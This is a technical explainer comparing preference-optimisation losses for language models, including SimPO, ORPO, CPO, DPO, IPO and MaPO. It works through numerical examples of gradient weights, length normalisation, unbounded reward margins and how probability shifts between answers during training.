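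Suppose the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected one has −1.0. P is then 0.45 for the chosen answer and 0.37 for the rejected one, their odds are 0.82 and 0.58, and the ratio is 1.40. The weight is 0.42. With λ at 0.1, the value for ORPO's Mistral model, the preference term raises A(w) with a strength of 0.076 and lowers A(l) with a strength of 0.066. Both are small compared with the SFT term's strength of 1, which fits the ORPO paper's claim that a minor penalty is enough.

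Hong and colleagues justify using odds instead of plain probabilities with an argument about scale. For the pair above, the log of the probability ratio is 0.2 and the log of the odds ratio is 0.34, so the odds version reaches any given value of the loss with a smaller gap between the answers' probabilities. They illustrate this with 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1, for which the log odds ratio is spread more widely than the log probability ratio. They conclude that a loss on the probability ratio would suppress rejected answers too strongly while the model is still learning the task. But for uniform random numbers, multiplying the log probability ratio by about 1.8 gives it the same standard deviation as the log odds ratio, and Hong and colleagues tried only multipliers of 0.2 and 1.

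*Rainbow PO*, a study that breaks preference losses down into shared components, supports the view that the odds are not essential. In it, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) show that, when the chosen answer already has the higher average, ORPO's preference term is close to

−log σ( (A(w) − A(l))/(1 − P(l)) )

For the example pair, the expression inside the sigmoid is approximately 0.32, and the exact value is 0.34. ORPO is therefore roughly a reference-free DPO loss on average log-probabilities, with a β that varies from pair to pair, plus an SFT term.

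### SimPO

Simple Preference Optimization has the shortest recipe. It scores answers by β · A(y), subtracts a constant target margin γ from the reward margin, and leaves out the SFT term:

−log σ( β · A(w) − β · A(l) − γ )

A gradient step raises A(w) and lowers A(l), both with a strength of β · weight, where

weight = σ(γ − reward margin)

With β at 2 and γ at 1, the pair from the ORPO example has implicit rewards of −1.6 and −2.0. The reward margin of 0.4 is 0.6 short of the target, so the loss is 1.04 and the weight is σ(0.6) = 0.65. Without the target margin, the weight would be 0.40 because the ranking is already correct. The table shows what happens as training widens the margin.

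| Reward margin | Weight with γ = 1 | Weight with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The name "target margin" is a little misleading, because the weight is still 0.5 at the target and training continues past it. The constant makes the gradient fade later but sets no limit, whereas the δ in SLiC-HF is a real stopping point.

The two constants are also on different scales. With β at 2, a reward margin of 1 means a gap of 0.5 in average log-probability, which for two answers of 100 tokens each is a gap of 50 in total log-probability. SLiC-HF would have stopped widening the total gap once it reached 1.

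The next table applies all five language-model losses to the example pair, assuming both answers have 100 tokens, which makes the absolute margin 20. The weights exclude their constant multipliers, so they show which losses are still separating the pair but not how large a training step each would produce.

| Objective | Score | Weight on the pair | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average | 0 | Yes |
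| SLiC-HF (δ = 1) | Sum | 0 | Yes |
| CPO (β = 0.1) | Sum | 0.12 | Yes |
| ORPO | Log odds of the average | 0.42 | Yes |
| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) | Average | 0.65 | No |

SimPO gives more weight than the other four objectives to a pair that the policy already ranks correctly. It is also the only one of the five without a separate term to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling.

SimPO's β multiplies an average over the answer's tokens, while DPO's multiplies a sum, so SimPO's is set far higher than DPO's usual 0.01 to 0.1. For an answer of 200 tokens, a β of 2 on the average is equivalent to 0.01 on the sum. Meng and colleagues used a β of 2 or 2.5 in their main runs and values of γ from 0.3 to 1.6.

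### Length normalisation

The summed score in CPO and SLiC-HF brings back length bias. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The sums are −160 and −100, so the absolute margin is −60, and a loss on the sums treats the pair as badly misranked. With β at 0.1, the weight is 0.998. If the rejected answer's score stayed fixed, training would have to raise the chosen answer's average to −0.5 to make the sums equal.

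If we swap the labels so that the shorter answer is the chosen one, the absolute margin becomes +60 and the weight falls to 0.002. The loss on the sums then barely changes the model, although the rejected answer is still more probable per token. With summed scores, pairs in which the longer answer won therefore affect training much more than pairs in which the shorter one won. Meng and colleagues argue that this inflates the probability of long sequences and makes degenerate text more likely.

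Averaging removes the asymmetry and also changes the size of the updates. In a loss on sums, every token in both answers gets the same weight, so long answers contribute more to the gradient than short ones. SimPO divides each token's weight by the length of its answer, which evens out the answers' total contributions.

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO's two components by removing them one at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a Mistral model that had only basic SFT (Base) and for a version with more thorough instruction tuning (Instruct).

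| Version | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| Without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| With γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |

Removing length normalisation reduced performance the most in both settings, and the models wrote long, repetitive answers. Setting γ to zero lowered the Base model's score by 4.7 points but the Instruct model's by only 1.2. The full Instruct run used a γ of 0.3, compared with 1.6 for the Base run, so setting it to zero was a smaller change.

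The effect also appears in the probabilities. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the length of held-out answers and their average log-probability per token under the trained model. A high correlation means that the model tends to assign higher per-token probabilities to long answers than to short ones. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which was close to the SFT model's value before preference training.

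DPO lies in between because subtracting the reference model's sum cancels much of the length effect. Removing the reference model without averaging therefore removes a length correction as well as the anchor. This may be one reason the plain reference-free loss in the previous section, which used sums, produced answers about twice as long as DPO's. However, the correlation does not directly predict length, since DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, despite its higher correlation.

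Length normalisation also helps when the objective keeps the reference model. When Zhao and colleagues added it to DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the RainbowPO experiments, the length-controlled score rose from 41.9% to 44.3% and the answers became about 10% shorter. Some of SimPO's advantage over standard DPO could come from length normalisation, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of dropping the reference model.

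Meng and colleagues present the average log-probability per token as the quantity that guides generation, so that SimPO's reward always matches the model's output. By their measure, the two match by definition, because the reward is that average multiplied by β. But Chen and colleagues pointed out that the average is only an approximate guide to what a model will write, so SimPO brings the training score closer to generation without making the two identical.

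### The target margin as a stand-in for the reference model

Meng and colleagues motivate the target margin γ by analogy with classifiers, which often generalise better when training demands a clear gap between classes. If this fully explained why γ helps, adding it to DPO should help too. But when Zhao and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO's score fell steadily as γ increased. They propose instead that γ substitutes for a reference model.

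The argument starts from DPO with length normalisation. Writing A_ref(y) for the average log-probability under the reference model, its loss is

−log σ( β(A(w) − A(l)) − β(A_ref(w) − A_ref(l)) )

SimPO replaces the second term with a constant, γ. The two losses are therefore identical if the reference model's average log-probability per token is higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one by exactly γ/β in every pair. (The RainbowPO paper gives this gap as γ, which is correct only when β is 1.) With β at 2 and γ at 1, the gap for this imaginary reference model is 0.5, or a factor of 1.65 in probability per token.

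On this reading, SimPO replaces a real reference model, which often ranks training pairs wrongly, with an imaginary one that ranks every pair correctly. This explains why SimPO avoids premature satisfaction, which requires a negative reference margin. A positive margin, such as γ, keeps the weight high for longer, as in the table of SimPO's weights.

The imaginary model is also a poor substitute for a real one because it assigns the same gap to a pair with a clear winner and to a nearly tied pair, whereas a real model's gap varies with the pair. If a prompt has more than two answers, a single model may not be able to assign the same gap to every pair. For example, if three answers are ranked A, B and C, and the gap is 0.5 both between A and B and between B and C, the gap between A and C must be 1, not 0.5. The equivalence holds for datasets with one pair per prompt, which is the format Meng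 and colleagues used.

SimPO's constant γ reproduces the reference model's effect on the gradient weight but, more important for drift, contains no information about the starting model. In DPO, the reference model's probabilities remain in the loss throughout training. In SimPO, the starting model determines the first gradient weights, because the policy's initial scores depend on it, but those scores are not kept in the loss afterwards.

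If γ and the reference margin are interchangeable, a loss can also contain some of each. Zhao and colleagues combined them with a mixing constant α between 0 and 1:

−log σ( β(A(w) − A(l)) − αβ(A_ref(w) − A_ref(l)) − (1 − α)γ )

Setting α to 0 gives SimPO and setting it to 1 gives length-normalised DPO. An intermediate value did better than either. Adding the mixture to length-normalised DPO raised the length-controlled score from 44.3% to 47.5% with GPT-4 as the judge, but only from 61.4% to 61.9% with Llama-3-70B. Removing the mixture from the final RainbowPO recipe lowered the score by 1.1 points with GPT-4 as the judge and raised it by 0.7 with Llama. These results come from one model and one benchmark, so the evidence for mixing is suggestive at most.

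The failure of γ to help in DPO supports the stand-in account more strongly, but it too has an exception. HyPO, which clips negative reference margins to zero, has a real reference model, yet adding a constant still improved its score by 1.5 points. The constant may help whenever the reference term is absent or too small, which would be consistent with both results.

### MaPO and reference mismatch

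The same trade-off appears in image generation, where preference data can differ more visibly from the starting model's output than in text. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes two forms of "reference mismatch", its term for a large difference between the images in the preference data and those the reference model tends to produce.

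In a reference-chosen mismatch, the reference model assigns much lower probability to the chosen images than to the rejected ones, so the reference margin is negative, as with anchor mismatch in language models. This happens, for example, when the chosen images are pixel art and the model usually produces realistic pictures.

In a reference-rejected mismatch, the reference model already strongly favours the chosen images. Hong and colleagues argue that DPO then has little to add, because the ranking is correct before training begins. The loss doesn't support this argument, because DPO gives a pair with a positive reference margin more weight than a reference-free logistic loss would. If DPO performs badly on such data, something else must be the cause.

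MaPO needs a different score because a diffusion model has no token probabilities. Such a model learns to predict the noise that training has mixed into an image, and it generates a picture by removing noise over many steps. A low prediction error e(y) on an image y corresponds roughly to a high probability of generating it. MaPO converts the error into a score

φ(y) = e(y)/(exp(e(y)) − 1)

which falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows. The full loss is

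e(w) − β log σ( T(φ(w) − φ(l)) )

where T is the number of denoising steps. The first term is the standard training loss on the chosen image and does the job of an SFT term. (It uses a simpler weighting of the steps than the error inside φ does.) The second term has a weight of σ(T(φ(l) − φ(w))), and it lowers the error on the chosen image and raises the error on the rejected one.

The shape of φ moderates the second effect. Its slope shrinks from 0.5 at an error near zero to 0.34 at an error of 1 and 0.11 at an error of 3, so the push on a rejected image weakens as the model gets worse at producing it. The slope of a log-probability score, by contrast, stays the same however improbable the answer becomes. MaPO's reward margin also can't exceed T, because φ stays between 0 and 1. With the usual 1,000 steps, this limit is far above the point where the sigmoid flattens out, so it has little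 practical effect.

To test MaPO, Hong and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to build small datasets with deliberate mismatches. They generated the chosen images with an added style instruction, such as "Pixel art style image", and asked for realistic pictures for the rejected ones. GPT-4o, acting as judge, picked MaPO's pictures over those from a diffusion version of DPO in more than 73% of comparisons for a cartoon style and in almost all for pixel art. Lowering DPO's β from 2,500 to 50 still did not produce the cartoon style. On a safety dataset with sexual images on the rejected side, the judge picked MaPO's pictures 87% of the time.

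The advantage was much smaller on Pick-a-Pic v2, a general collection of a million image pairs where the mismatch is mild. MaPO scored 6.17 against DPO's 6.03 on an aesthetic measure. The two were nearly level on two measures of human preference, with MaPO scoring 31.2 against DPO's 31.1 on one and 22.5 against 22.7 on the other. Dropping the reference model helped most where the preferred images differed most from the starting model's output.

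## Why the reward margin can grow without limit

SimPO's loss for a pair depends only on the reward margin. With m standing for that margin, the loss is

−log σ(m − γ) = log(1 + exp(γ − m))

The slope of this function is −σ(γ − m), which is negative for every m, so increasing the margin lowers the loss however large the margin already is. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, so no finite margin minimises the loss.

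The target margin γ only makes the gradient fade later. With γ at 1, the gradient weight is 0.5 at the target (m = 1), 0.047 at m = 4 and about 0.0009 at m = 8.

The preference terms in CPO and ORPO apply the same logistic loss to different scores, so they have no finite minimum either. Their SFT terms raise the chosen answer's probability, which widens the margin further, and don't directly limit how far the rejected answer's probability can fall. RRHF and SLiC-HF also lack a reference model, but their hinge losses have zero gradient once the chosen answer is far enough ahead. The logistic loss therefore makes the margin unbounded, and DPO uses it too.

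### The ceiling on the chosen answer

A log-probability can't exceed zero. If the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −0.8 and β is 2, its implicit reward is −1.6. Raising that reward can add at most 1.6 to the margin, and only if the model becomes certain of every token. Any further growth has to come from lowering the rejected answer's log-probability, which has no lower limit.

In the example pair from the previous section, the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.0, which gives a reward margin of 0.4. If the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 1, the margin would rise to 2.0. To reach 4 with the chosen answer unchanged, the rejected answer's average has to fall from −1.0 to −2.8, so the typical probability of its tokens drops from 37% to 6%. Over 100 tokens, its total log-probability falls by 180 nats (units of natural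 logarithm).

ORPO is a partial exception because the odds P/(1 − P) grow without limit as P approaches 1. But log odds of 4 require P to be 0.98, far above the example answer's 0.45.

In practice, the chosen answer's log-probability may not move towards its ceiling. Meng and colleagues found that a larger γ tended to lower the average log-probability of chosen answers. Held-out ranking accuracy kept rising with γ, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose at first and then fell. When the chosen answer loses probability, the rejected answer has to lose even more for the margin to grow. The next section explains where that probability goes.

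### When disagreement gives a finite optimum

The margin diverges only if the labels for a pair always agree. Suppose that a share p of the labels favours w and the remaining 1 − p favours l. The average loss is then

−p · log σ(m − γ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m − γ)

The second term grows roughly in proportion to m, so it eventually outweighs the gain from the first. The minimum lies where the two slopes cancel:

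p · σ(γ − m) = (1 − p) · σ(γ + m)

When γ = 0, the solution is m = log(p/(1 − p)), which is the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to that level of agreement. The values in the table are solutions of the equation, not measurements from training runs.

| Share of labels favouring w | Best margin with γ = 0 | Best margin with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 |
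| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 7.91 |
| 100% | none | none |

A finite reward margin can still mean an enormous difference in probability. With β at 2, SimPO reaches the margin of 1.39 for 80% agreement when the average log-probabilities differ by 0.69, so the chosen answer's tokens are typically twice as probable as the rejected one's. If both answers have 200 tokens, their total log-probabilities differ by about 139 nats, which makes the chosen answer about 10⁶⁰ times as probable. DPO with β at 0.1 reaches the same reward margin with a relative margin of 13.9 nats, a factor of about a million. These figures are again arithmetic, not experimental results. The tenfold gap comes entirely from the choice of β, and DPO with β at 0.01, the value that did best in some of the experiments described earlier, would also need 139 nats.

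The reference model affects where the optimum lies. DPO's optimum is 139 nats above the reference margin, while SimPO's is 139 nats above zero. If the starting model favours the rejected answer by 60 nats, DPO's optimum is a margin of +79 and SimPO's is +139, so SimPO has to raise the margin by 60 nats more than DPO does. If the starting model favours the chosen answer by 60 nats, SimPO has to raise the margin by 60 nats less than DPO does.

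Disagreement among raters rarely sets this limit directly, because most preference datasets hold only one label per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. Three independent raters would all choose w about half the time, and a single label always gives an observed preference of either 0% or 100%.

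Any limit therefore has to come from other pairs. If similar pairs have opposite labels and the model can't distinguish them, widening the margin on one narrows it on the other. But a model with billions of parameters, trained for long enough on about 60,000 pairs, can probably distinguish most of them. It can then fit the mistaken labels as well as the correct ones, and the margins on the mislabelled pairs grow in favour of the worse response.

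### How fast the margin grows

Growth slows as the margin widens because the gradient weight shrinks. In the simplest case, with one pair, a constant learning rate and γ at 0, each small step raises the margin m in proportion to σ(−m). If the margin starts at zero and initially grows at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, it reaches 2.2 after 10 units, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. Every tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

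Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result for linear models. They studied logistic regression without regularisation on separable data, which some setting of the weights classifies without error. Under gradient descent, the weight vector grows without limit, logarithmically with training time, while its direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the closest examples. The proof extends to other losses that keep falling towards a limit at infinity. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, the weights grow steadily late in such training while slowly rotating towards their final direction.

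A language model is not linear, so the theorem is only a guide. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended it to homogeneous networks and saw margins keep growing in small image classifiers. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Transformers, the networks behind language models, don't fully meet this condition. The margin's growth also depends on the optimiser. Meng and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The steps therefore don't shrink in proportion to the gradient, and the margin can grow faster than logarithmically.

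This growth does little harm in a classifier, because the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses convergence to the maximum-margin direction to explain why classifiers work well on new data. Soudry and colleagues also see this convergence as a reason continued training can help after the training error reaches zero, even if the validation loss rises.

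That reassurance doesn't apply to a policy, because a policy generates text by sampling from its probabilities. If training doubles every log-probability gap without changing any ranking, odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1 and the policy generates noticeably different text. This is consistent with the experiment by Chen and colleagues in which ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

How large the margin grows in practice therefore depends on when training ends. Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three passes over the data and found that one generally worked best for all the methods they compared. With a batch size of 128, one pass over roughly 60,000 pairs takes about 470 steps. They also kept the learning rate at or below one millionth. Since the loss itself has no stopping point, the step count and learning rate keep the margin finite in these runs.

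The training loss keeps falling, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. The loss on held-out pairs is more informative. Suppose training gives every pair the same margin in favour of the usually preferred kind of answer, and 20% of the held-out labels favour the other kind. With γ at 0, raising the margin from 1.39 to 4.6 lowers the loss on correctly fitted training pairs from 0.22 to 0.01 but raises the average held-out loss from 0.50 to 0.93. Liu and colleagues chose their checkpoints by validation loss for a similar reason. But validation loss isn't a complete safeguard. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the win rate was already falling while the loss on test data was still improving.

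### Why DPO's reference model doesn't stop the growth

DPO's loss has β times the reference margin where SimPO's has γ. This term is constant for each pair because the reference model is frozen. It shifts the loss curve sideways without giving it a minimum, so DPO's reward margin can also grow without limit on pairs whose labels always agree.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concluded from the RLHF objective that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences approach certainty. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that 100% preference only with an infinite reward difference. Substituting that difference into the formula for the optimal policy gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on this pair.

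They confirmed the effect on a toy problem with three possible answers, a, b and c, and one comparison for each pair, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. They trained a policy with three adjustable scores for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO moved all the probability to answer a at every strength of regularisation they tried. They also report the reverse effect, in which DPO drives the probability of an answer that never wins a comparison towards zero. They expect this to be more common in real data, because many answers will have no recorded win when the set of possible answers is large and the dataset is small. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, no rejected answer has a recorded win.

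Ordinary RLHF has some protection that DPO lacks. Its reward model is trained on the same unanimous labels, so its optimal rewards would also be infinite. But developers regularise the reward model, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice it underfits, so it outputs finite rewards. The second stage then balances these finite rewards against the KL penalty, which gives a finite solution. DPO merges the two stages and loses the benefit of the underfitted reward model.

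More recent theory also treats this as a weakness of DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that as DPO training continues, answer quality can fall below the initial model's even while the loss decreases. In its comparison of performance guarantees, standard DPO needs data that cover the answers of every policy under consideration. Adding an SFT term, or replacing the KL divergence with a stricter measure of distance, reduces the requirement to covering a single policy.

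Removing the reference model therefore does not make the reward margin unbounded, since the margin was already unbounded under DPO. When labels disagree, the optimum is finite, and DPO sets it relative to the reference model. A reference-free loss has no such reference point, so it lacks the information about the starting model that the reference point contains.

### IPO and its finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss to restore the limit. They start from a general objective:

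maximise the average of Ψ(p(y preferred to y′)) minus τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is sampled from the policy, the comparison answer y′ comes from the process that produced the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. τ plays the same role as β in RLHF. If Ψ(q) is log(q/(1 − q)) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. This Ψ has no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ by 2.3, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90% does.

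Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, Ψ(q) = q, which can't exceed 1. In the solution, the relative margin between two answers equals the difference between their average win rates divided by τ, so it can't exceed 1/τ. To train on recorded labels, IPO counts each pair twice. The relative margin of w over l has a target of 1/τ because w won, and the relative margin of l over w has a target of 0 because l lost. The two squared errors balance halfway between these targets, which gives the loss

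(relative margin − 1/(2τ))²

The gradient is zero at the target margin and changes sign beyond it, so training shrinks a margin that is too large. DPO and SimPO always push the margin up on a pair with a consistent label. The hinge loss in SLiC-HF stops increasing the margin once it reaches the threshold, but doesn't reduce it.

If a share p of the labels favours response w, the optimal relative margin under IPO is (2p − 1)/(2τ). With τ at 0.1, this is 3 nats for 80% agreement and 5 nats for complete agreement. Under DPO with β at 0.1, the optimal margin is 13.9 nats for 80% agreement, and there is no finite optimum for complete agreement. Mistaking an 80% preference for a unanimous one therefore makes the IPO target 2 nats too high, but lets the DPO margin grow without limit.

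Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two answers that are equally probable under the reference model, where every label favours the same one. Their formula gives the preferred answer a probability of 51% when τ is 10, 62% when τ is 1 and 99% when τ is 0.1, while DPO converges to 100% at every value of τ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the difference to the quadratic loss, which discourages the log-probability ratio between two answers from moving too far from the reference model's ratio.

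However, IPO still has anchor mismatch. For a consistently labelled pair, its optimal margin is the reference margin plus 1/(2τ). Chen and colleagues show that this leaves the ranking wrong whenever the reference margin is below −1/(2τ). With τ at 0.1, a reference margin of −50 rises only to −45. DPO could correct such a pair with enough training, but IPO reaches zero loss while the policy still prefers the rejected answer. A smaller τ corrects more pairs but also allows larger margins on every pair.

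*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO also limits the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, but not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the data compare only two of three possible answers, and the target ratio between them is 2.7. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0% minimises the loss, and so does one that gives them 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the solution is unique only if the data can contain every answer that the reference model can produce, and they give a similar three-answer example in which it is not unique. A preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible answers to each prompt, so IPO prevents reward drift on the training pairs but not policy drift.

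The finite target also did not produce better scores in the comparison by Meng and colleagues, who tuned τ over four values between 0.01 and 1. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 11.8% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20.3% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-Base | 14.4% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 35.6% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

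IPO came last of the three with every starting model. The runs made only one pass over the data, so an unbounded margin had little time to cause problems, and the results are weak evidence about longer training. They show that an unbounded loss can work well when training is short, and that a bounded loss does not automatically improve quality.

### The maximum-entropy derivation

The simplest reference-free loss can be derived from a reinforcement learning objective, just as DPO can. Liu and colleagues gave the derivation in 2024, and Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, applied it to SimPO. The objective replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy:

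maximise the average of r(x, y) over answers y written by the policy, plus β · H(π)

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's answers. It is zero for a policy that always writes the same answer and large for one that spreads its probability widely. The optimal policy is now exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), with no reference probability in front. From there the derivation follows the same steps as DPO's. The reward equals β log π_opt(y|x) + β log Z(x), the second term cancels between the two answers, and the loss is

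−log σ( β(S(w) − S(l)) )

This is CPO without its SFT term, and it is consistent with CPO's argument for a uniform reference. If there are N possible answers up to some maximum length, the KL divergence from the policy to the uniform distribution U is log N − H(π), so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising this divergence.

In this sense the plain reference-free loss does have an anchor, but a very poor one. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense, and U gives each of them the same probability as a fluent answer. DPO's optimal policy keeps nonsense improbable because the reference model does. In the maximum-entropy policy, nonsense is improbable only if its reward is low, and preference pairs seldom include nonsense from which a model could learn that reward. The objective itself does not preserve fluency, but a policy trained with it can stay fluent because it starts from a fluent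 model and doesn't move far enough to lose that ability.

Liu and colleagues found that this loss worked best with a β of 100, compared with 0.01 for DPO. They suggest that the extra entropy helps prevent degenerate text. Another possible explanation is that a β of 100 on summed log-probabilities makes the logistic loss behave much like a hinge. At an absolute margin of only 0.1 nats, the gradient weight is already below 0.0001, so training nearly stops pushing a pair apart once the ranking is correct. The plain loss therefore did best at a setting that discourages large margins. But SimPO does well with a much smaller effective β, since its β of 2 on the average log-probability is equivalent to 0.01 on the sum for a 200-token answer. Small margins are therefore not a general requirement for reference-free training.

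Çağatan and Akgün present SimPO as a form of maximum-entropy learning, but their derivation leads only to the plain loss. They say that length normalisation and the target margin don't follow from it, and describe both as empirical additions.

SimPO normalises for length by dividing β by the length of each answer. The leftover term for each answer is then β log Z(x) divided by that answer's length, so the terms for w and l cancel only if the two answers are equally long. When the lengths differ, SimPO's loss is not the maximum-entropy loss with a rescaled constant.

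The target margin is incompatible with the Bradley-Terry model in a different way. Meng and colleagues compare γ to home advantage, a constant that statisticians add to the model when one side has a known advantage before the match. In SimPO, however, γ counts against whichever answer won. Suppose two answers have equal rewards and γ is 1. The formula gives each answer a 27% chance of beating the other, although one of them has to win. This is also why the best margin for 80% agreement is 2.15 when γ is 1, whereas the Bradley-Terry reward difference is 1.39. Çağatan and Akgün claim that SimPO inherits DPO's consistency under the Bradley-Terry model, but that can hold only when γ is zero.

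The derivation therefore gives SimPO limited theoretical support, and the online experiments in the same paper, covered in a later section, give reason for caution about relying on entropy as a safeguard.

The unbounded margin is different from what Raheja and Pochhi call "preference collapse", in which maximising reward without a KL penalty produces a deterministic policy. Their theorem assumes a fixed reward function and an objective that also has no entropy bonus. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the policy that maximises this objective always produces the first. The maximum-entropy policy with β at 1 produces it 73% of the time. The reference-free loss derived from the maximum-entropy policy leads to a deterministic choice between two answers only if the inferred reward difference is infinite. Unanimous labels have this effect, as they do in DPO.

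## Where the probability goes as the margin grows

A preference loss compares two answers, but the policy divides its probability among every answer it could write. When the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, the probability they lose moves to other answers. The loss doesn't depend on which answers receive it, so the margin can widen while the policy gets worse.

### A three-answer example

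Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, each one token long. One is chosen, one is rejected, and the third appears in no preference pair. The table shows the plain reference-free loss, with β = 1 and γ = 0, for a starting policy and two policies that training might produce.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Third answer | Log-ratio of chosen to rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.69 |
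| Chosen answer falls | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| Chosen answer rises | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.400 | 4.6 | 0.01 |

Both outcomes have the same log-ratio and therefore the same loss. But in the middle row, the chosen answer has lost two-thirds of its probability, and the policy writes the third answer nine times out of ten. Whether this is harmful depends on the quality of the third answer. The share of good answers rises from 70% to 99.9% if the third answer is as good as the chosen one, but falls from 30% to 10% if it is as bad as the rejected one.

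The same problem can occur in DPO, which uses a reference model. When the starting policy is also the reference model, DPO gives the same losses. The chosen and rejected answers start out equally likely, so the reference margin is zero and the relative margin equals the absolute one. The outcomes differ in their KL divergence from the starting policy, which is 0.61 nats in the middle row and 0.38 in the last, but DPO's loss doesn't compute it.

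The loss permits the middle row, but that alone doesn't explain why training would lead there. If each answer had its own score, a gradient step would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. At a log-ratio of 4.6, the chosen, rejected and third answers would then have probabilities of 0.875, 0.009 and 0.117. But in a language model, all answers share the same parameters, and researchers have proposed several explanations of how this can lower the chosen answer's probability.

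### Gradient entanglement

The most general account comes from Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They calculate what one small training step does to each answer separately. Let g_w be the gradient of log π(w|x), which is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen answer's log-probability fastest, and let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, which gives

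change in log π(w|x) ≈ C · (|g_w|² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(l|x) ≈ C · (g_w·g_l − |g_l|²)

where C is the product of the learning rate, β and the gradient weight. The inner product g_w·g_l measures how much a step that raises one answer also raises the other. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C · |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative, so the margin grows in any case. But the chosen answer falls if g_w·g_l is larger than |g_w|², and the rejected answer rises if g_w·g_l is larger than |g_l|². Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

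For example, suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is 1.6, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the rejected answer's by −2.4, in units of C. The margin grows by 1.8 even though both answers become less likely. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, so this is the usual pattern.

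They tested the account by training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to summarise forum posts with a range of objectives, including four of the reference-free ones. Under SimPO, the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries both fell, as the total log-probabilities did under DPO. Under CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, the chosen summaries became more likely. The SFT term in those three losses adds to the push along g_w and leaves the push along g_l unchanged. The chosen summaries also became more likely under DPOP, a variant of DPO that keeps the reference model and penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability. In this experiment, whether the loss directly supported the chosen answer mattered more than whether it had a reference model.

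Length normalisation changes the balance between the two pushes. SimPO divides each gradient by the length of its answer, so the chosen answer rises if

g_w·g_l < (length of l / length of w) · |g_w|²

If the rejected answer in the example is twice as long as the chosen one, the limit doubles from 1 to 2, and the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 0.2 instead of falling by 0.6. If the chosen answer is instead twice as long as the rejected one and the gradients stay the same, the limit drops to 0.5 and the chosen answer's log-probability falls more steeply. Yuan and colleagues argue that SimPO is more likely than DPO to move the two answers in opposite directions when their lengths differ a lot, since the longer answer then tends to have a much larger gradient. When the answers are the same length, normalisation doesn't change the condition.

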